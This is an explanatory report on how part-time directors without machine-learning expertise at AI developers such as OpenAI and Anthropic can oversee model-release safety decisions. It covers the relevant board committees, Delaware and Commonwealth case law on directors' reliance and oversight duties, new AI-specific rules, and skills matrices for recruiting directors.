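# How part-time directors without technical expertise can oversee safety decisions at AI developers

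## What part-time directors at AI developers decide, and what they know

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company has a board of directors, a small group that has authority over the chief executive and is legally accountable for the company's conduct. Most of these directors serve part-time. Many made their careers in law, finance, medicine, government or general management, and some of them sit on the committees that oversee decisions about whether a powerful new model is safe to release.

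A lay director is a board member without training or working experience in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produces AI models. An expert in another field, such as a surgeon or a retired general, can be a lay director at an AI company. Hospitals, banks and mining companies have long had lay directors of their own. AI developers have less experience with them, and the products their directors oversee change within months.

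### Boards, directors and committees

In a 2023 public explanation of its governance, Anthropic said that the board selects and oversees the company's leaders, above all the chief executive, and that those leaders hire and manage the employees. At an AI developer, managers decide how to train a model, how to test it and what to charge for it. The board approves the large plans, questions the managers about results and replaces the chief executive if it loses confidence in him. OpenAI's board tried to do this on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

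A non-executive director, or outside director in American usage, sits on a company's board but is not part of its management. Palazzolo's May 2026 organisation chart, *Anthropic*, listed seven members of Anthropic's board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, run the company. The other five were non-executive directors: Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former corporate finance chief and White House official.

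A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns to study one subject closely. An audit committee, for example, goes through the accounts with the auditors before the other directors approve them. A safety committee does similar work on the dangers of the company's products. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints and removes every director of the commercial company.

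OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that affects what their directors may consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model for the public's sake therefore has a legal basis for saying so.

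### The decision to release a model

A release decision is a decision to make a model available outside the company or to extend its use, with or without conditions. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes one that Anthropic made in April 2026. Internal tests had shown that Claude Mythos could discover security flaws that nobody had yet noticed in widely used browsers and operating systems, and could break in through them, so hackers might have misused it. Anthropic announced that it would restrict access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with added safeguards on certain high-risk cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. It kept the original Mythos for selected partners.

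Directors who oversee a release decision have more to consider than whether to release the model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary on the prospectus, notes that Anthropic decides case by case and may delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use.

Anthropic learned about Mythos from safety evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. In a simple evaluation of hacking ability, testers might give the model a program with a security flaw they already know about and record whether the model finds the flaw and writes a working attack. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our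 safety & security practices* (2024) that its system cards cover a model's capabilities and risks, the findings of outside testers who attacked the model to expose weaknesses, and the measures OpenAI took in response.

Developers decide in advance how to respond to test results. They set this out in a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains published rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives someone with only basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If the evaluations indicate that a new model has reached that point, the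 company may release it only with stronger protection, such as filters that block requests about biological weapons.

Managers apply these rules first. Stokel-Walker writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. Sharma points out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already create.

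Part-time directors usually learn of a decision late, when managers have made it or are about to. OpenAI's committee has explicit authority to halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about the prospectus that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on releases.

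A safety committee's work also extends beyond single releases. OpenAI's committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes, then examined the criteria and test results that OpenAI had used to judge its o1 model fit for launch. In 2024 OpenAI made the committee responsible for approving the company's safety framework and promised it regular reports on current and future models and on the results of monitoring after release.

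### Who sits on the safety committees

The table lists the members of both committees. The first four names come from OpenAI's announcement of September 2024, and Stokel-Walker still described Kolter as chair in November 2026. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. The Anthropic names come from a Reuters report, carried by KSL, on the October 2026 prospectus.

| Committee | Member | Professional background | Machine-learning background | Date of the listing |
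|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair) | Director of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | September 2024; November 2026 as chair |
| OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Technology executive; not a safety researcher | September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | No | September 2024 |
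| OpenAI | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | No | September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center; former US government adviser | Yes | September 2026 |
| Anthropic, safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan | Physician; chief executive of Novartis | No | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper; former deputy White House chief of staff | No | October 2026 |

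The directors' technical expertise varies. Kolter runs a university machine learning department. Christiano, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), was among the pioneers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. He did that work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021. Nakasone, Seligman, Narasimhan and Liddell are lay directors. D'Angelo is harder to classify, since a person can run a software company for years without training a model or designing a safety test.

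Both researchers are directors at OpenAI. Neither of the two members of Anthropic's committee comes from machine learning. The company's full board includes a longtime machine-learning researcher, Dario Amodei, but he is the chief executive, and the committee exists partly to oversee his decisions.

Lay members bring relevant knowledge. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* profiles Narasimhan, who earned a medical degree at Harvard, worked at the World Health Organization and became head of drug development at Novartis. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Like a decision to release an AI model, the approval of a medicine depends on whether evidence from trials justifies exposing the public to a risk. Liddell has managed the finances of very large companies, according to the career summary Anthropic gave when it appointed him, and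 can ask what a three-month delay would cost. Nakasone led the US National Security Agency, so a model's hacking ability is closer to his profession than to most professors'. Safety evaluations also cover biology and chemistry, in which a machine-learning specialist may be a layperson too.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are not directors themselves and hold no financial stake in the company. CNA reports that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, said that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. In his view, this weakened the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change the company's governance.

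The trustees, too, come mostly from outside AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four of them in October 2026, with one seat vacant:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who leads the Center for a New American Security and, as Anthropic notes, has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department
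- Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, whose research on banks and financial crises won him a Nobel Prize, as Anthropic (2026) recorded on his appointment
- Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. That description fitted the first trustees, in 2023, better than it fits these four, because the first group included Christiano. Stubbs uses AI tools daily in his research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, but his career has not been in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

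That judgement describes the trustees' careers fairly, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the trust is for. If its main power is to choose directors, the trustees need to recognise good ones, and experience of large institutions helps with that. That experience is not enough if the trust advises on the risk of a particular model.

### How much time directors have

Directors are also limited by the time they have, and this applies to the specialists too. US non-profits report each director's average weekly hours on their annual tax return, Form 990. OpenAI's return for 2022 listed three hours a week for outside directors, including Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd. Earlier returns listed an hour or two. Three hours a week is about 156 hours a year, or four full working weeks, to cover finance, appointments, legal matters and everything else on a board's agenda.

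These figures are rough and predate the Safety and Security Committee, whose members may well give more time, but they still indicate the scale. Less than three months passed between Anthropic's announcement about Mythos and the general release of Fable 5. In that time, a director on the 2022 schedule would have had fewer than forty hours for all board business, including any reading on why Mythos needed restriction and whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the autumn of 2026.

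Most committee members also have demanding work elsewhere. Narasimhan runs a company that operates in around 120 countries. In its announcement, OpenAI introduced D'Angelo as the chief executive of Quora and Kolter as the head of a university department. Nakasone became the founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI named him to the reshaped committee. Outside directors commonly hold such posts, and companies value them partly for that experience, but the work leaves them little time to learn the subject.

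### The people who know most are the people under oversight

The central difficulty is that directors have to oversee the judgement of the people who know most about a model's risk, the managers and researchers who built it. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies know their models better than anyone, to the extent that anyone understands them.

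Employees choose which dangers to test for, then design and run the tests. They also decide whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Others condense the results into a report, which senior managers present to the directors on the committee. At OpenAI, leadership briefs the committee on the evaluations for each major release, although the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Because people select information at every step, a doubt that was plain to the testers can be reduced to a footnote by the time the directors meet, even if everyone acts in good faith.

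OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. Their stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with them. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, and people still dispute what happened. The case is therefore weak evidence about safety oversight, but it shows how quickly a board's position becomes untenable once the directors doubt what the chief executive tells them.

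Financial pressure makes it harder for lay directors to know whether they can trust a company's safety judgments. NPR reported that after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react to decisions that favour safety over profit, and that investors will then have reason to press the company. Amodei responded that Anthropic will take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". A lay director cannot tell from this statement whether the company has read a particular set of test results too generously. The prospect of profit can influence directors too. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker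 that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

Directors often cannot get the answer from insiders, because the insiders do not know it either. Anthropic told prospective investors that it could not assure them it would correctly identify which capabilities need restriction, or that its safeguards would be adequate. Specialists outside management are also uncertain. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He added that these numbers express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that yields precise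 or stable estimates.

A director without technical expertise has trouble distinguishing what the engineers could explain in an afternoon from what nobody knows, and a briefing can sound confident about both. Suppose two groups of engineers disagree about whether the latest model is safe. A specialist on the committee can read the test logs and assess the arguments, although a specialist from outside the company knows the field better than this particular model and depends on the company for access to it. A director who cannot follow the arguments has to decide whom to believe. The person in the room whom that director knows best is usually the chief executive, who has his own view of whether the model is safe.

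The decision to release a model is partly a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit. Knowledge of machine learning can't settle that question, and a former judge or health official may reason about it better than an engineer. But nobody can weigh a risk without some idea of its size, and directors without technical expertise depend on other people's estimates for that.

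Christiano wrote in the same statement that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Directors are better placed to judge because, if they know what to ask for, they can call for documents the public never sees, question the researchers who ran the tests and pay outsiders to repeat the tests.

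## What the law lets directors leave to experts

Directors who can't read a test log have to rely on someone else to tell them what it shows, and company law allows this within limits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their most important limits come from that state's statutes and its Court of Chancery, where judges decide company disputes without a jury. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. If the directors had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves and acted in good faith, a judge will usually let the decision stand, even if it turned out disastrously. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this as deference to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully.

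A lay director will find it hardest to show that he informed himself, since most of what he knows about a model comes from other people.

### When reliance protects a director

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, its employees or a committee of the board. They may also rely on anyone else, such as an outside testing firm, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

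Good faith requires more than honesty. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute oral presentation from the chief executive and had seen no written analysis of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not protect them, because it covers "good faith, not blind, reliance", and the chief executive knew too little about the deal for his remarks to count as a report. The directors lost this protection even though they were experienced business people deciding a business question. A safety committee that approved a release after a short talk without papers would have a similar problem, however eminent the speaker.

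A director also cannot rely on advice in good faith once he has a reason to doubt it. Suppose a departing researcher tells a committee member that the testers gave the model too few attempts at a dangerous task. If the risk report leaves this out, the member cannot simply accept the report's conclusion. He needs to ask the testers about it, though he does not need to work out for himself how many attempts would have been enough.

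A director must reasonably believe that the adviser is competent on the particular question. A security firm may be excellent at judging whether a thief could copy a model from the company's servers but unqualified to judge whether the model could help someone culture a virus. A director can check an auditor's or actuary's licence, but model testing has no comparable long-established licence, so the director has to check whether the adviser's past work involved the same kind of danger. The statute protects a reasonable belief, so a director who checked and was misled is still protected.

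Directors taking reasonable care to select an adviser must consider the adviser's own interests. In the 2014 *Rural Metro* case, over the sale of an ambulance company, the Court of Chancery found that the bank advising the board had also been seeking business from the bidders, and that the directors had failed to monitor the bank. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that the judge's reading of "fully protected" left conscientious directors with less protection than the phrase suggests. A court may publish a finding that a director failed in his duty even if he owes no damages.

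As worded, the provision applies the tests of competence and careful selection only to outsiders, and directors who rely on the company's own staff need only do so in good faith. In practice the difference is small, because a director cannot rely in good faith on an employee he knows lacks the necessary competence. The provision also protects directors outside the safety committee when they rely on its report. Lay members of the committee who defer to one specialist colleague are less clearly protected. The provision lists committees but not individual directors, so these members would have to argue that the colleague counts as some other person whom the company selected with care.

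In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney severance package worth about $140 million, the Delaware Supreme Court listed the ways a plaintiff can defeat directors' defence that they relied on an expert. Following the statute, a plaintiff can show that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not do so in good faith, did not reasonably believe the expert was competent, or were at fault for selecting the expert carelessly. The court added that the defence fails if the directors missed a point so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said, or if the decision amounted to waste or fraud. The part about obvious omissions matters most to a lay director. If a report recommends releasing a model but states that the testers examined an earlier version, a director needs no technical expertise to ask whether the results apply to the version being released.

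Lawyers have also debated whether section 141(e) protects directors who stand to gain from the decision. Uebler (2010) argued in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that it should protect every director who reasonably relied in good faith on expert advice, including those who stand to gain. He was arguing that courts should change how they read the statute, so a director with a large shareholding would be unwise to count on this protection.

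### The duty to set up a system and watch it

Section 141(e) protects directors who use the information they receive. It doesn't help a board that never arranged to receive any.

The duty to make such arrangements takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid doctors for sending it patients. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to put in place any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it and so could not learn of risks that needed their attention. Both require bad faith, which is much more than carelessness. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for an honest lapse of care, but not for bad faith, because bad faith is a breach of loyalty.

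For two decades plaintiffs almost never got past the first stage of such a claim. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries, whose business was almost entirely ice cream, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and it recalled everything it had on sale. Managers had received warnings from inspectors and from their own tests, but the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with government inspections and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient. As Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* recounts, the court treated food safety as "mission critical", and later judges applied the same reasoning to a drug company's compliance with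 federal rules and to a parts maker's financial reporting.

The fullest example is *In re Boeing* (2021). Boeing had fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a faulty reading. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. Stockholders then sued the directors on the company's behalf. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. From the board's own minutes and papers, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) drew the following picture:

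- No committee of the board had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly with financial risk and legal compliance.
- The board did not discuss aircraft safety regularly, and its agendas had no standing place for it.
- No rule required managers to report to the board on safety. Managers reported when they chose to, and what they sent was mostly favourable or concerned business strategy.
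- Managers had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX that never reached the directors.
- After the Lion Air crash, the directors treated it as a problem of publicity and litigation. In February 2019 they put off an internal investigation, and they did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second crash.

The judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, also found signs that the directors knew they should have been doing more. The lead director had told journalists that the board met very quickly after the first crash and assessed the aircraft's safety, but the records did not support his account.

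A director could have corrected any of this without knowing aeronautical engineering. A former diplomat could have proposed a safety committee, asked for a quarterly report or insisted on an investigation in November 2018. The court did not have to decide whether the directors would have understood the information they then received.

Zurn let the main claims against the directors go ahead. She dismissed those against the company's officers, who had run the aircraft programme, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. Insurers paid the settlement, and Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The allegations listed above are well documented, but no court tried the facts because the case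 settled.

Much of the case depended on records. Stockholders in Delaware can demand certain company documents before they sue, and Zurn was willing to infer that if the documents showed no discussion of safety, none had taken place. For that reason, Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) advised boards to write down what they do. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to demand documents, mostly to formal materials such as minutes and board papers, so a safety committee's minutes now matter even more.

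### How often such claims succeed

In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed the ruling in a short series of recent cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a "corporate trauma" involving product safety. Delaware judges still describe a Caremark claim as possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win, and most such claims fail at the first stage.

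In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers broke into the network-management company SolarWinds and used its software updates to reach thousands of its customers. Stockholders sued, alleging that the board had gone 26 months without a report on cybersecurity from the committees responsible for it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. The board had assigned cybersecurity to functioning committees, one of which had been briefed on it, and the judge held that a poor reporting system is not evidence of bad faith. He also gave weight to the fact that the directors had managed a business risk badly but had not let the company break the law.

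An AI developer's directors have a weaker claim to the same leniency than they did in the years when few laws governed the safety of models. California now requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaching a framework can also breach state law. A court that considered the safety of ice cream central to an ice-cream maker would probably also consider model safety central to a company that sells almost nothing but models.

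A public benefit corporation's directors have extra protection when they weigh profit against the public interest. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, such a decision satisfies their duties if it was informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. A decision to release a model after properly weighing the danger is therefore as hard to challenge as a decision to hold it back. People harmed by the model cannot sue under these provisions, but stockholders can if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock-market listing therefore considerably widened the group of possible plaintiffs.

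Directors still have a duty to monitor the company. The law protects an informed balancing decision, and directors without a reporting system cannot easily claim to have made one. One difference for OpenAI's committee is that its members serve the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with no stockholders to bring a case like the one against Boeing. State attorneys general supervise charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California have their own agreements with OpenAI.

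### Courts that expect directors to understand

English and Australian courts expect directors to know more themselves. They also ask whether a director took reasonable care, and a claimant can prove a lack of reasonable care more easily than bad faith.

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million in unauthorised deals. He had been reporting very large profits from trading that his superiors believed carried almost no risk. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the government asked the High Court to disqualify three of the bank's senior executives from serving as directors. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker disqualified them for between four and six years, and described directors' duties in terms that English judges still use. Directors must acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the company's business to do their job properly. They may delegate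 work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must keep supervising those people. How closely they must supervise depends on the facts of each case, including the director's role and pay.

The three men worked full-time in the bank, and one of them was directly responsible for Leeson's trading, so the ruling does not mean that a part-time director must understand every product. English statute now requires each director to show the skill that anyone in that post should have, plus any extra skill that director has. A machine-learning professor would therefore be held to a higher standard than a retired lawyer on the same board, but the lawyer could not use total ignorance of the product as a defence.

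The Australian case of *ASIC v Healey* (2011) concerned part-time directors. The board of Centro, a shopping-centre group, approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of debt due within a year as long-term debt and omitted US$1.75 billion of guarantees. The directors had relied on the finance staff and on the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had also missed the error. The Federal Court held that all of them, including six non-executives, had breached their duty. They knew, or should have known, about the loans from earlier board papers, and would have found the mistake if they had read the accounts carefully. Justice Middleton accepted that they were intelligent, experienced and conscientious. When they complained about the volume of paper, he answered that a board can control the information it receives. He imposed no fine or ban on the non-executives because he considered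 the public finding enough.

*Healey* went further than Delaware law would, but the ruling depended on Australian law making directors personally responsible for approving the accounts, and on the error requiring only basic financial literacy to notice. Directors usually have no such responsibility for an AI developer's risk report, and noticing an error in one usually takes more than basic knowledge. The nearest comparison is a risk report that the board must approve, as Anthropic's board sometimes must. A director who signed such a report without reading it, or without knowing what a capability threshold is, would be in much the same position as Centro's directors.

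The same regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), later tried to extend this approach from accounts to risk. It sued the whole former board of the casino company Star Entertainment over money laundering. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* (2026) says the case concerned Star's dealings with Suncity, a business that brought wealthy gamblers to the casino, and misleading answers to its bank about Chinese payment cards that customers had used to fund gambling. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' (AICD) *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), this was the first such case against a board over its oversight of non-financial risk.

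Justice Michael Lee gave judgment on 5 March 2026. ASIC lost against all seven non-executive directors and announced that it would not appeal (ASIC, *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). It won against Matt Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the general counsel. In June, the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and barred him from managing companies for six years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). It fined Martin A$400,000 and barred her for seven years.

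The difference lay mainly in what each group had known. Executives had failed to pass serious warnings up to the board, and HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* (2026) notes that courts judge directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Seah and Marazita, of the firm Wotton Kearney, still conclude from the judgment that non-executives may rely on management but must actively question what it tells them. They add that a court may expect more care in a high-risk industry, and that an excessive volume of board papers is no excuse. Ashurst (2026) cautions that AI cannot replace genuine engagement with those papers, which may be especially relevant to directors who have free access to their company's own chatbot.

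Under the Boeing case, if directors say that a warning never reached them, a Delaware court will ask what they had done to make sure that warnings would. At least in Delaware, this limits the advantage that the Star ruling could seem to give directors who know little.

### Rules written for AI developers

These general duties apply to any company. Three newer sets of rules and promises apply specifically to AI developers, and none requires a director to know anything about machine learning.

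The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter that applies to developers of the most capable models. The chapter's eighth commitment, on responsibility, requires a company that signs to define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The company can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The board must also see that the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. A lay committee could cite this requirement when asking for its own adviser.

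Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. But the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it manages the same risks. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model, but not its directors, up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

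California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The law leaves the form of those practices to the company and does not require a board committee. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company is implementing its framework, so a company can't describe a vigilant safety committee in its framework unless it has one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

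California law requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious safety concerns. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though a report need not go to an officer or director accused in it. Unlike the Boeing board, which received only what managers chose to send, these directors have a legal right to see the complaints.

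In Washington the approach has been voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, and an external auditor or evaluator. Each company also promised to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee is to oversee the people who run and check the controls, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

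The commitment does not define independence or set qualifications for members. Anthropic's committee of two lay directors appears to meet it. OpenAI's case is less clear because its committee sits under the foundation's board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and provides for no penalties and no agency to supervise the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same ideas.

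CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would aim to have its independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. A company would face no penalty for missing that date. But if a model later caused serious harm, stockholders in a Delaware company could ask for the committee's minutes, and a judge would notice if there were none.

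## Recruiting directors against a skills matrix

The White House accord leaves each board to work out what the members of its independent committee need to know. Many boards use a skills matrix for this, a table that compares the skills a board needs with those its members have. The board uses the table to find gaps and to write a description of the person it wants to recruit for a new seat.

### Where the practice comes from

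Larger listed companies in Australia have used skills matrices for several years to find gaps in their boards' skills, according to AICD's *Checklist for assessing board composition*. The ASX Corporate Governance Council writes governance standards for companies listed on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX). Since July 2014, its recommendation 2.2 has asked each listed company to publish a matrix of the skills that its board "has or is looking to achieve", or explain why it has not. AICD's *Should skill matrices include boardroom behaviour* reports that about 93 per cent of the companies surveyed in the ASX 200, an index of the largest listed companies, published one.

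The recommendation lets a company list either the skills its board has or the skills it wants, so a company can comply with a table that doesn't show any gaps between the two.

The ASX Corporate Governance Council's *Corporate Governance Principles and Recommendations* (2019) also says that a board should collectively have knowledge "of the entity and the industry in which it operates". In July 2026 ASX consulted on a new edition. Its summary of the same principle asks for "a broad range of experience, skills and knowledge" and does not mention the industry. A board of distinguished people from outside AI would meet the new description more easily than the old one.

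The UK Corporate Governance Code calls for boards and their committees to have a combination of skills, experience and knowledge, but not for a published skills matrix. It relies more on evaluation. *Self or other* (2020), a study of directors' attitudes to board reviews, records that since 2010 the Code has urged large companies to have outsiders evaluate the board at least every three years. These reviews give outsiders a regular chance to question the skills that directors claim.

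In the United States, investors pressed companies to publish skills matrices. Federal rules already required listed companies to explain which experience and skills led them to nominate each director, and those rules now apply to Anthropic. In September 2017, New York City's pension funds and Scott Stringer, the city comptroller who oversaw their investments, wrote to the boards of 151 companies asking them to publish a standard matrix of their directors' skills, race and gender.

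Investors had a practical reason to want published skills matrices. A large fund votes on directors at too many companies to study each candidate, so it often follows the advice of firms such as ISS, which sell voting recommendations. *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2025), a study by the finance professor David Becher and his co-authors, treats the matrices as the companies' response, an easier way for investors to see what each director offers.

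The rest of the method concerns the skills matrix that a board makes privately to find its own weaknesses, not the one that a company publishes to win votes.

### From decisions to scores

The board first lists the decisions it expects to face over the next two or three years, then names the skill that someone in the room needs for each one. Many boards start from their members' careers instead. Board Intelligence's *Board skills matrix* says that most skills tables record who has a finance background or has sat on an audit committee, but not whether the board can handle the decisions ahead. The company sells products to boards, so it has an interest in finding fault, but its criticism fits the published tables described below.

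For a safety committee at an AI developer, the first two steps might produce this:

| Decision | What at least one member must be able to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to question a release when test results fall just short of a capability threshold | Judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the dangerous ability, and whether the result could be luck | Machine learning; test design and statistics |
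| Whether to approve a change to the safety framework | Work out which dangers the new wording would let through | Machine learning; running a hazardous operation |
| Whether the company protects its models well enough against theft | Question the people who attacked the company's systems as an exercise, and check that managers fixed what they found | Security |
| What to do when a released model causes harm | Act on incomplete facts, and know whom the company must tell | Running a hazardous operation; law |

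The board then defines levels for each skill, using evidence that another person could check. Words such as "strong" or "some exposure" leave members free to place themselves where they like. For test design and statistics, a scale from 0 to 3 could run as follows:

- 0: no training or work in the subject.
- 1: has taken a course and can explain the main ideas to a colleague, such as why a test can miss an ability that a model has.
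- 2: has made decisions that depended on such tests, for instance on a panel that monitored clinical trials.
- 3: has designed such tests and answered for the results, as published work or former colleagues can confirm.

In the machine-learning column, candidates who have only bought AI software for a company or used a chatbot every day should score 0. Level 2 should require work on training or testing models.

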